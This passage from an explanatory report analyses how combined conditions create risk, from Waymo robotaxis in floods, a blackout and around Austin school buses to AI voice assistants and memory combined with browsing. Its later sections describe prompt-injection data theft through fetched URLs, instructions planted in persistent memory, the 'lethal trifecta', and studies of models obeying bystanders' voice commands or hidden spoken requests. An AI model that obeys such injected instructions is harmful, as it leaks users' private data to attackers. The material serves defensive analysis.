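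Floods stopped the service again in November. On the morning of November 18, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams that day. Another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026).

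The car on Oak Street stopped instead of driving into the flood, which is roughly what the San Antonio car should have done. But stopping causes problems too, and how serious they are depends on whether other drivers can get past. Lowering the threshold for stopping will keep more cars out of creeks but leave more of them blocking traffic, unless the cars also get better at judging how deep the water is.

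Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before it stopped all Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. that morning, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). That was still too late for some of the cars. Waymo stopped sooner for the next storm, pausing Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23 because of forecasts of heavy storms, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid travel, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. At Christmas 2025 it had waited for a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Acting on forecasts is safer, but forecasts are sometimes wrong, and each false alarm leaves a city without robotaxis. Weather forecasts also can't predict a flood from a burst water main. When AJC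 asked how a car would respond to a flood that the weather hadn't caused, Waymo did not answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure on the utility PG&E's network blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

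Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the cars' delays to waits for confirmation from remote staff, rather than to an inability to handle dark traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, a car asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Because so many signals were dark at once, these requests spiked and a backlog built up. Some cars waited for answers and added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. The police were directing traffic by hand, and the city was advising people to stay at home. Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

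The stoppages happened only because dark signals coincided with a large fleet and a limited number of remote staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a car requests confirmation at 5% of the dark signals it reaches, and that the staff can answer 300 requests an hour.

| Cars | Dark signals met per car per hour | Requests per hour | Growth of the queue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 100 | None |
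| 800 | 5 | 200 | None |
| 400 | 10 | 200 | None |
| 800 | 10 | 400 | 100 |

Doubling either the fleet or the number of dark signals alone causes no lasting queue, but doubling both adds 100 unanswered requests every hour. After three hours, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request has to wait an hour. If the harm is the queue's hourly growth, the interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100, so all of the harm comes from the combination. The queue can form even when no car has a fault, so an engineer could test one car at a thousand dark signals and see it get a quick answer every time.

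Waymo's history fits this pattern. The company set up the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says the procedure worked well in smaller power cuts. The fleet then grew, but the procedure stayed the same until a large power cut overloaded it.

Stopped cars can also make the queue worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. In the example, some answers would go to cars that still couldn't move, so the real capacity would be below 300 an hour.

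Waymo's ODD statement describes the conditions around a single car and doesn't include fleet size or staffing. A company can therefore stay within its approved ODD and still create a new risk by adding cars. Adding remote staff would have reduced the risk without changing the ODD or the driving software.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example, if the chance of asking fell from 5% to 2%, the worst case would produce 160 requests an hour and there would be no queue. But the confirmations existed as a safety check, and Waymo has not said how often the staff corrected a car's choice. The change reduces delay but adds some danger if they did so regularly, and almost none if they hardly ever did. The figure of 7,000 successful crossings doesn't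 settle the question, because some may have succeeded only with help.

### Crash data on weather and light

Individual incidents can show that a combination of conditions is dangerous, but not how common such combinations are. Crash rates for each combination of weather, light and road type would help, but most published figures cover one condition at a time. Waymo (2019) cited a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of US crashes. The estimate doesn't separate rain on a dark freeway from rain on a city street at noon.

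The best-known study of automated cars in different conditions is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024). It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance systems to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that were otherwise similar. Vehicles with automated driving systems did better than human drivers in most situations, but not at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25) or when turning (1.98). These ratios mean that both circumstances were more common among the automated vehicles' crashes than among comparable human crashes.

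The study compares only crashes, so these ratios don't measure crash rates per mile. If, for example, 10% of automated cars' crashes and 2% of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, the odds ratio would be (10/90) ÷ (2/98), or about 5.4. The automated cars might be worse at handling low sun, or they might do more of their driving at those hours. The study also predates Waymo's public freeway service and the much larger fleets of 2026, so it is weak evidence about current cars.

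Each odds ratio measures how one circumstance distinguishes automated crashes from human ones, so the two ratios don't show whether light and turning interact. If the two effects multiplied, the ratio for turning at dusk would be 5.25 × 1.98, or about 10.4. To test this, a researcher has to add a term for the combination to the statistical model and estimate it from crashes that involved both. A combined ratio well above 10.4 would be evidence that turning at dusk is harder for automated cars than the separate results suggest.

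Operators' newer crash reports to NHTSA could answer more of this, because they record the weather, the light and the type of road. But they don't record how many miles the fleet drove in each combination, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Waymo could probably calculate the mileage itself, because its cars measure the weather as they drive.

Even with the mileage, rare combinations of conditions would be hard to study. Suppose that 20% of a fleet's miles are wet, 40% are at night and 10% are on fast roads, and that these conditions are independent. Only 0.8% of the miles are then wet, dark and fast at once, or 800,000 in every 100 million. Waymo had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles by December 2025. If injury crashes happened once in a million miles on average, the company would expect fewer than one in those 800,000 miles, and nobody could tell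 if the rate there were double the average.

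## Airports and new cities

When Waymo adds an airport or a new city, several driving conditions change at once, whereas rain and darkness are single conditions, even if they are hard to measure. The company may also need permission from bodies that don't judge how well the car drives.

### What an airport adds

A trip to an airport can involve a freeway, terminal roads that split and merge at short intervals, a crowded curb, and pedestrians with luggage stepping out between cars. The operator also needs a permit from the airport. Waymo's ODD statement for California does not list airports, and San José had been on its map since March 2025.

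On September 4, 2025, San José's city-owned airport (SJC) gave Waymo permission to operate there. SJC's *San José Mineta International Airport Set to Be the First Commercial Airport* (2025) announced that Waymo would first run driverless tests with its employees and then open rides to the public later that year. On September 15, Waymo notified the California Public Utilities Commission in a one-paragraph letter, Davidson's *Notice of Waymo passenger service operations at San José Mineta International Airport* (2025), which cites an operating condition of the company's certificate.

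The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* describes a three-phase permit for Waymo at San Francisco International Airport (SFO). The permit limits Waymo to designated roads and sets safety and reporting conditions.

| Step | San José | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to map the roads | No separate step announced | March 2025 |
| Airport permit | September 4, 2025 | September 2025 |
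| Tests with a specialist at the wheel | No separate step announced | Phase 1 |
| Driverless tests | Waymo employees | Phase 2, with Waymo employees and airport staff |
| Paying passengers | November 12, 2025 | Phase 3, from January 29, 2026, for selected riders |
| Pickup point | Terminals A and B | Rental Car Center |

SFO's phases are a good example of staged expansion. Phase 2 removed the specialist, and Phase 3 replaced employees with customers. But the cars avoided much of what makes an airport difficult. Passengers ride a train from the terminals to meet the car at the Rental Car Center (SFO, 2026). The original plan was to use the airport's Kiss & Fly area, also a short train ride away (Waymo, *From the road*, 2025). Waymo (2026) hoped to reach the terminals later.

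"Airport service" therefore meant something different in each place. In San José, the cars drove up to the terminals from the first day, which the airport's director attributed to its simple layout. A successful year there would be weak evidence that the same cars could handle SFO's terminal roads.

Waymo also began serving San José's airport on the same day it launched freeway service. SJC's *San José Mineta International Airport Becomes First Commercial Airport in California* (2025) lists central San José as a third addition that day. A ride from the terminal to San Francisco could combine all three. According to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, Waymo kept the freeways partly separate from the other two additions by offering them only to some riders, so others couldn't yet book that trip. Riders without freeway access could still take a Waymo from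 the terminal into central San José.

In Dallas, Waymo separated airport and freeway testing more clearly. Waymo reported that by August 2026 it was running driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field airport but had not yet started them on the city's freeways. It described freeways as the efficient way to reach the airport, so airport service could open without them, but trips would be slower.

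### What a new city adds

A new city has its own maps, signs, driving habits, weather, emergency services and rules. Denver, for example, gets far more snow than Phoenix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Austin police had trouble with how Waymo cars responded to officers' hand signals. A car may avoid pedestrians very well in every city and still misread a gesture it has rarely seen.

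Waymo stages its expansion into a new city mainly by changing who may ride. In July 2026, it was preparing driverless rides for employees in San Diego, and the last state approval came in August. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reported that San Diego was the company's immediate focus within a much larger approved area. KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) reported that public rides began on September 1. On October 14, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could ride.

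Waymo went from its first public riders to open access in six weeks in San Diego, after taking about six months in Dallas and Houston. It may have needed less local evidence by then, or it may have had more cars available.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) calls the driving system "highly transferable to new environments", but adds that Waymo completes "a thorough validation process" before it drives without a human in any new area. The letter gives no number of miles or list of local tests. Waymo also conducts a formal safety review of the system before deployment and has published the acceptance criteria, but the criteria alone don't show how much of the evidence for San Diego was collected there.

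Most of the safety evidence for a new city probably came from elsewhere, because local crash data accumulate too slowly. Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco). The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for humans and 0.7 for Waymo.

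If human drivers in a new city crash at the same rate as in Waymo's existing cities, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 800,000 miles there without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence and local data alone, that they are safer than human drivers. Fifty test cars driving 100 miles a day each would take 160 days to cover that distance. Even if they were as safe as Waymo's average, they would have only about a 58% chance of covering it without an injury crash.

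Waymo therefore has to assume that most of its cars' skill carries over to a new city, and use local driving to look for exceptions. This approach is reasonable for common events, such as a cyclist passing on the right, but weaker for rare ones. A fleet can meet the same rare event in several cities before anyone notices that the cars handle it badly.

### School buses in Austin

By March 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers across 37 square miles of Austin. In the following school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended, although Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait.

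Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) traces the fault to two parts of the driving software. The older part keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The newer part, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car on to clear the way.

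According to the filing, the older features had not caused this behavior before the new release. The fault therefore came from an interaction between pieces of software rather than between driving conditions, and it could appear without any change to Waymo's ODD. Waymo's earlier months in Austin couldn't have revealed it because the cars were running different software.

Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, on December 10. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions.

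The Austin Independent School District, which runs the buses, had a higher count. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the new software yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17.

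The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The pause would have kept Waymo's cars off the road while school buses were running, without affecting service during the rest of the day. Waymo declined, saying that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

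The violations continued well after the fix. FOX 7 Austin listed cases on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more than about eight weeks earlier, a lower rate than in the autumn, though schools were on holiday for part of that time.

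The January 12 case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes how the empty Waymo stopped correctly, before any other vehicle. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

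The remote check that delayed cars in the San Francisco power cut returned a wrong answer this time. Better driving software would help only if it made the check unnecessary or kept the car still despite the wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and cars can pass buses illegally without getting a ticket.

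### Was Austin the cause?

People noticed the problem mainly in Austin, but the faulty software was in the whole driverless fleet. School Bus Fleet reported that an investigation by the television station 11Alive found at least six cases in Atlanta. An Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open its first investigation in October 2025.

That incident also prompted Austin's school district to review its own bus-camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras film drivers who ignore the stop arm. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any violations, so without the cameras the district might have counted none.

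A city where cameras record violations can look much worse than one that relies on witnesses. Suppose that cars commit 50 violations in each of two cities. If cameras catch half of them in the first city and witnesses report a tenth in the second, the counts are 25 and 5. The difference in counts between Austin and Atlanta is close to this, though nobody has published the figures needed to show that cameras are the reason.

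Austin's streets may still have contributed. The January 12 bus stopped on an undivided five-lane road, where an oncoming car can be several lanes from the bus. To measure the city's effect, Waymo would have to compare violations per stopped bus in Austin with the rate on similar roads elsewhere, under the same software. Total violations wouldn't isolate that effect, because a city with more buses and more Waymos will have more violations even if its streets are no harder to drive.

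The district police's comparison of Waymo with human drivers has the same problem, because a fleet meets many stopped buses in a semester and one person meets few. About 98% of drivers who received a stop-arm ticket that semester didn't receive a second, which makes Waymo look unusually bad at learning. The comparison does show that a ticket to Waymo should have more effect than a ticket to a person, since one correction can reach every car.

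### The grid of cities and conditions

By November 2026, Waymo's service could be laid out as a grid, with cities as rows and conditions as columns. The table shows part of this grid just before the freeway pause.

| Area | Who could ride | Freeways | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | The public | Yes | Sky Harbor |
| San Francisco Bay Area | The public | Yes | San José terminals; SFO's Rental Car Center, which opened to selected riders |
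| Dallas | Anyone, since August | No; driverless tests planned in August | Driverless tests at Love Field in August |
| San Antonio | Anyone, since October | No | San Antonio International, since October |

Sources disagree about how many areas Waymo serves. Aguilar Prieto gives Waymo's own figure of 13 operating areas, while Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides. Potter probably included Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo had planned to offer rides to employees first. Thirteen is the better count of areas with public service. The service included freeways in only five of them.

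Legal approval to drive on freeways did not guarantee freeway service in every city. Waymo's California ODD included freeways throughout the approved territory, but the company offered no freeway rides in San Diego. In Dallas, it treated freeway driving as something to test separately, planning a new round of driverless tests there even though it had been carrying passengers on freeways elsewhere since 2025.

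It withdrew service in larger pieces. In November it stopped freeway service in all five areas at once, and during the May floods it paused service in whole cities. The school-bus fault affected every row of the grid because all the cars ran the same software.

The steps that riders hear about, such as an airport or a city, are thus often broader than the ones engineers have to test. Even Waymo doesn't always add one condition at a time. It opened San José's airport, freeways and a new service area on the same day. The software release behind the school-bus recall added no city, road type or weather, so a regulator watching only the grid would have had no reason to ask for new tests.

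## Voice: a new channel for the same assistant

Voice looks more like a driving condition than any other feature that developers add to AI assistants. It changes how users send requests and receive answers, but it may not change what the assistant can do. If the developer turns voice off, the assistant still works in text.

How separate voice really is depends on how the developer builds it, because a new voice button can hide a change of software.

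### A chain of models or a single one

The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). One model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. The language model can be the same one that answers typed messages, so most of what the developer learned by testing it on text still applies. The new risks come mainly from the transcription and speech models. For example, the transcription model might drop the "don't" from "don't send it".

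A chain also discards tone, accent and background noise. This makes conversation stilted, but it helps keep the earlier test results valid, because the language model can't react to sounds it doesn't receive.

OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain of separate models with a single model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one neural network that takes in and produces text and audio, and responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average. The network receives sounds that no text test contains, such as a child's voice or a television, and it can produce sounds as well as words. Because this design changes the model instead of adding a channel to one already tested, as the chain does, the developer has to test the model again.

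According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, when OpenAI's latest text model was GPT-5.5. Users who tapped the voice button were therefore also switching to an older model.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released that month, combines the two designs. An audio model listens and speaks at the same time, and hands web searches and harder questions to a text model. The text model's safety training applies to the work it receives, but the audio model decides what to hand over and answers the rest itself. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how outside developers can choose the text model, including one from another company. OpenAI therefore can't test every pairing in advance.

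### What OpenAI tested for voice alone

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who together spoke 45 languages, and turned the problems they found into measurements. On rare occasions, the model began imitating the user's voice without being asked, which a text model cannot do. OpenAI limited the product to preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off the output if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

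OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people from their voices. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The model was still supposed to name the speaker of a famous quotation, and its success rate rose from 70% to 83%.

OpenAI converted its existing text tests into synthetic speech to check whether the safety results carried over to voice. The model avoided unsafe answers in 99% of the text tests and 100% of the audio tests, and avoided needless refusals in 89% for text and 91% for audio. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. Its testers also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, so the similar scores are good evidence only for clean speech.

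OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) partly fills this gap with recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The scores compare GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode, and higher scores are safer.

| Topic | Real recordings: old → new | Synthetic speech: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
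| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, the new model did better with synthetic speech but slightly worse with real users, although the decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI built the test with real recordings around cases that the old model had handled imperfectly, which favors the new model because almost any different model would avoid some of those mistakes. Both tests also compare one voice product with another, so they can't show whether talking to ChatGPT is riskier than typing to it.

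### Refusals in speech and in text

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight versions of speech models the same requests in speech and in text, in English and Chinese. When no one tried to trick the models, they refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. GPT-4o's audio version and all the open models refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest refusal rate, 82.5% for English text, but it refused 92.1% in clean audio.

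They also tested safeguards other than refusing harmful requests. When asked to repeat, format or save a credential such as an API key, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 24% of text cases and 78% of clean speech cases. A developer who checked only refusals would have concluded that the model's text safeguards worked in speech.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in refusals themselves. The study tested eight models in five languages with recordings of real people, and counted answers that were unsafe or controversial. The odds of such an answer were 0.38 times as high for text-only requests as for requests whose harmful part was spoken. For example, if speech produced such answers 20% of the time, text would produce them about 9% of the time. The increase was mostly in open models, which may be why Wang and colleagues, who tested a different set of models,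 saw so little of it. *RedVox* also included stereotypes, which models seldom refuse outright. Its participants spoke the harmful content but typed the question about it, so the study doesn't cover fully spoken requests.

One of their comparisons separates the effect of audio from the effect of speech. They attached a recording of silence or background noise to a written request and left the words unchanged. Most of the open models then gave more harmful answers, by as much as 20% for Voxtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The recordings contained no speech, so mishearing can't explain the difference, which makes this the clearest sign that an audio input can change how a model treats text.

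Some of the apparent safety in speech was accidental. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gave fully unsafe answers 1.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. A successor that understood spoken requests better would lose that protection unless it also refused more often.

Wang and colleagues also tested requests that are harmless as text but risky in a particular voice, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Pro identified the speaker as a child 83% of the time, but only 40% of its answers took this into account. That share rose to 85% when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child. The risk already exists in text, where a child can type without being recognized, but voice extends it to children too young to type.

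### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Refusal tests can't measure how talking to an assistant every day affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of this by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about anything, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal one, which made nine groups.

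The dependence scores below are on a scale from 1 to 5 and adjust for how long people used the chatbot.

| Group | Average minutes a day | Emotional dependence, compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | — |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 |

People who talked to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on it than people who typed for the same length of time. These advantages faded among people who used it for longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less with other people than heavy users of text did.

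Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot may make voice look better than it is. Voice led people to use the chatbot longer, and longer use went with more loneliness and dependence. If the longer use caused some of that dependence, the adjusted figures leave out part of voice's effect. But the trial didn't assign how long people talked, so they may instead have talked more because they had become lonelier or more dependent.

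The topic of conversation mattered too. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, so a developer couldn't prevent dependence simply by keeping a voice assistant to practical subjects.

The replies also differed in empathy, which an automated classifier found in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) offers a possible reason: a listener can't skim, so a spoken reply to someone in distress may have to leave out something a written one would include, such as naming the danger or telling the person what to do. But in the trial, OpenAI's instructions made the neutral voice more professional, so the instructions may explain the difference better than the spoken format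 does.

### Voice with memory

An assistant that talks and remembers a user's life could become something like a companion. OpenAI raised this concern in its 2024 GPT-4o card, arguing that an assistant that completes tasks and remembers key details could encourage over-reliance and that audio might deepen the attachment, but it did not measure these effects. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic but not memory, so their trial can't show whether voice and memory together cause more dependence than expected from their separate effects.

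Measuring the interaction would take a lot of people, divided into four groups: text and voice, each with and without memory. Dependence scores in the trial had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week. If a new trial divided 981 people equally among the four groups, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 0.09 before any adjustment for starting scores, which is almost as large as the effect of the engaging voice.

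GPT-Live launched with memory, and OpenAI said it would monitor emotional reliance afterward. But if most users have both voice and memory on, monitoring can't easily show whether the combination causes any such reliance.

### Voice with tools

Typed commands usually come from the person at the keyboard, but a microphone picks up everyone in the room. If the assistant can only talk, overhearing a stranger usually leads to an unwanted reply at worst, but an assistant with tools may send a message or place an order.

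Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, measured this with 400 pairs of recordings. In one recording of each pair, the user sets the scene and then gives a command. In the other, a bystander with a different, more distant voice gives the same command after a 0.6-second pause, and the assistant should stay silent. Kimi-Audio, the best of six models without special training at staying silent, did so only 14% of the time, and it chose the right tool for only 53% of the real user's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's.

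Some of the failures may have been spoken replies rather than actions, so the rate of wrong actions could be lower than these figures suggest. Whatever the exact rate, almost all of it is interaction. Let the harm be an action that a bystander's speech sets off. Without tools there is no action, and without voice the assistant doesn't hear the bystander, so in the interaction formula the other three terms are zero:

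I(voice, tools) = R(voice with tools)

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem without tools when they hid an unsafe spoken request beneath a harmless one. Some models complied with the hidden request. In 47% to 82% of those cases, depending on the model, the same model had responded safely when given the unsafe request alone. Testing each request separately would have missed many of the failures.

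Training can reduce the problem with bystanders. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-Omni, on examples of both kinds of recording. Before training, it never stayed silent when the bystander spoke. Afterward, it did so 91.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, and it still chose the right tool for every command from the nearby user. These pairs used the same kinds of scripts and synthetic voices as the training examples, so the model may do worse in a real kitchen.

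Developers can also test the pairing before release. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) provides more than 6,000 synthetic spoken queries for assistants with tools, including some the assistant should refuse. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that several people share.

Voice is easy to withdraw, and a developer can do so selectively. GPT-Live's safeguards can end a single risky conversation, and parents can turn voice off for a teenager. A developer can also keep both voice and tools but forbid using them together, as Waymo did with fast roads that were likely to flood. This rule is easier to enforce than Waymo's because the harness can always detect whether a request came through the microphone, while Waymo had to predict flooding.

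OpenAI launched GPT-Live without code execution and with few tools of its own, and promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before adding more. It was staging the combination of voice and tools rather than either feature alone. But the limit didn't cover the tools of the models behind GPT-Live, and by September developers could connect it to the programming agent Codex. OpenAI's sample code gives Codex read-only access, which a developer can change by editing one line. With read-only access, a command from across the room could make Codex read the user's files but not change them.

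## Memory combined with browsing

Memory adds facts about the user from earlier conversations to the model's context, and browsing adds pages that strangers wrote. With both features on, the user's private details are in the same context as text that an attacker may have written. Researchers have exploited this combination in ChatGPT and Claude.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the harness has to store facts and put them back into the context later. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes the two methods Claude used until the summer of 2026. Once a day, the system summarized the user's recent conversations in a few paragraphs and added the summary to every new conversation. Claude could also use a tool to search the full history.

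In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary for most users. Claude now saves facts during the conversation in short files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude uses the same files in ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product in which it carries out tasks for the user. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. It never stores government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

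Without browsing, the main risk of memory is an answer based on a wrong or outdated fact. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI measured factual recall of 82.8% for ChatGPT's 2026 memory system, up from 67.9% in 2025. Another person with access to the account could also get the stored facts by asking the assistant for them. But a remote attacker is unlikely to read or change those facts unless the user uploads a file or connects an app that contains the attacker's text.

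### How an assistant reads a page

When Claude decides that it needs a page, Anthropic's servers retrieve the text and add it to the context, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*. Claude then analyzes the text and writes its answer, which can go wrong if the page is mistaken or contains a prompt injection.

Opening a page also sends information out. The site's owner can see the address the assistant requested, and that address can contain data. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that an attacker might trick a model into requesting an address that includes the user's email address or the title of a document. If the assistant has no memory and no connected accounts, only the current conversation can leak this way, and the injected instruction disappears from the context when the user starts a new conversation.

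### What changes when both are on

A hostile web page can get the model to include a stored fact in something it sends. It can also get the model to save an instruction or a false fact to memory as if it came from the user.

An injected instruction does longer-lasting harm if the assistant saves it to memory. Suppose a user has five conversations a day with 10 private messages in each, and the instruction makes the assistant leak every message. With browsing alone, the attacker gets at most the 10 messages in the conversation where the assistant read the page. If the assistant also has memory, the instruction returns in every later conversation, so an attacker whose instruction goes undeleted for 30 days gets 5 × 10 × 30 = 1,500 messages. Memory alone leaks nothing here, so the interaction is 1,500 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 1,490 messages per successful attack.

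Most of that harm happens after the assistant has finished reading the page. Rain and darkness have a combined effect on a car only while both are present, but a page that an assistant reads on Monday can lead to harm on Friday. A developer therefore has to continue testing the pair in later conversations, including some with features, such as email, that weren't in use when the memory was saved.

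### The lethal trifecta

On June 16, 2025, Simon Willison gave a name to the combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an AI agent. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines it, the trifecta consists of:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way that text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
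- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The underlying problem is that models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably rank them by source. Labels that rank some instructions above others, like those in Codex, influence the model but don't guarantee that it follows the ranking.

The interaction formula extends to three parts by taking out whatever the pairs and the single parts already account for:

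I(A,B,C) = R(A,B,C) − R(A,B) − R(A,C) − R(B,C) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(none)

Suppose the harm is theft of private data by an outsider. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to carry instructions, and a way to get the data out. The theft is impossible if any of these is missing, so every term after R(A,B,C) is zero and all of the risk comes from the interaction of the three. A developer could therefore test every pair of abilities, find no thefts, and still release a product that leaks private data.

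Testing every group of three features isn't practical either, since 20 features make 1,140 such groups. A shortcut is to sort features by which of the three abilities in Willison's definition they provide.

| Feature | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes | Only if something has planted it | No |
| Page fetching | No | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
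| Web search | No | Yes | Sometimes, through the search terms |
| Showing images from the web | No | No | Yes, through the image's address |
| Uploaded files | Often | Yes, if someone else wrote them | No |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant can send |

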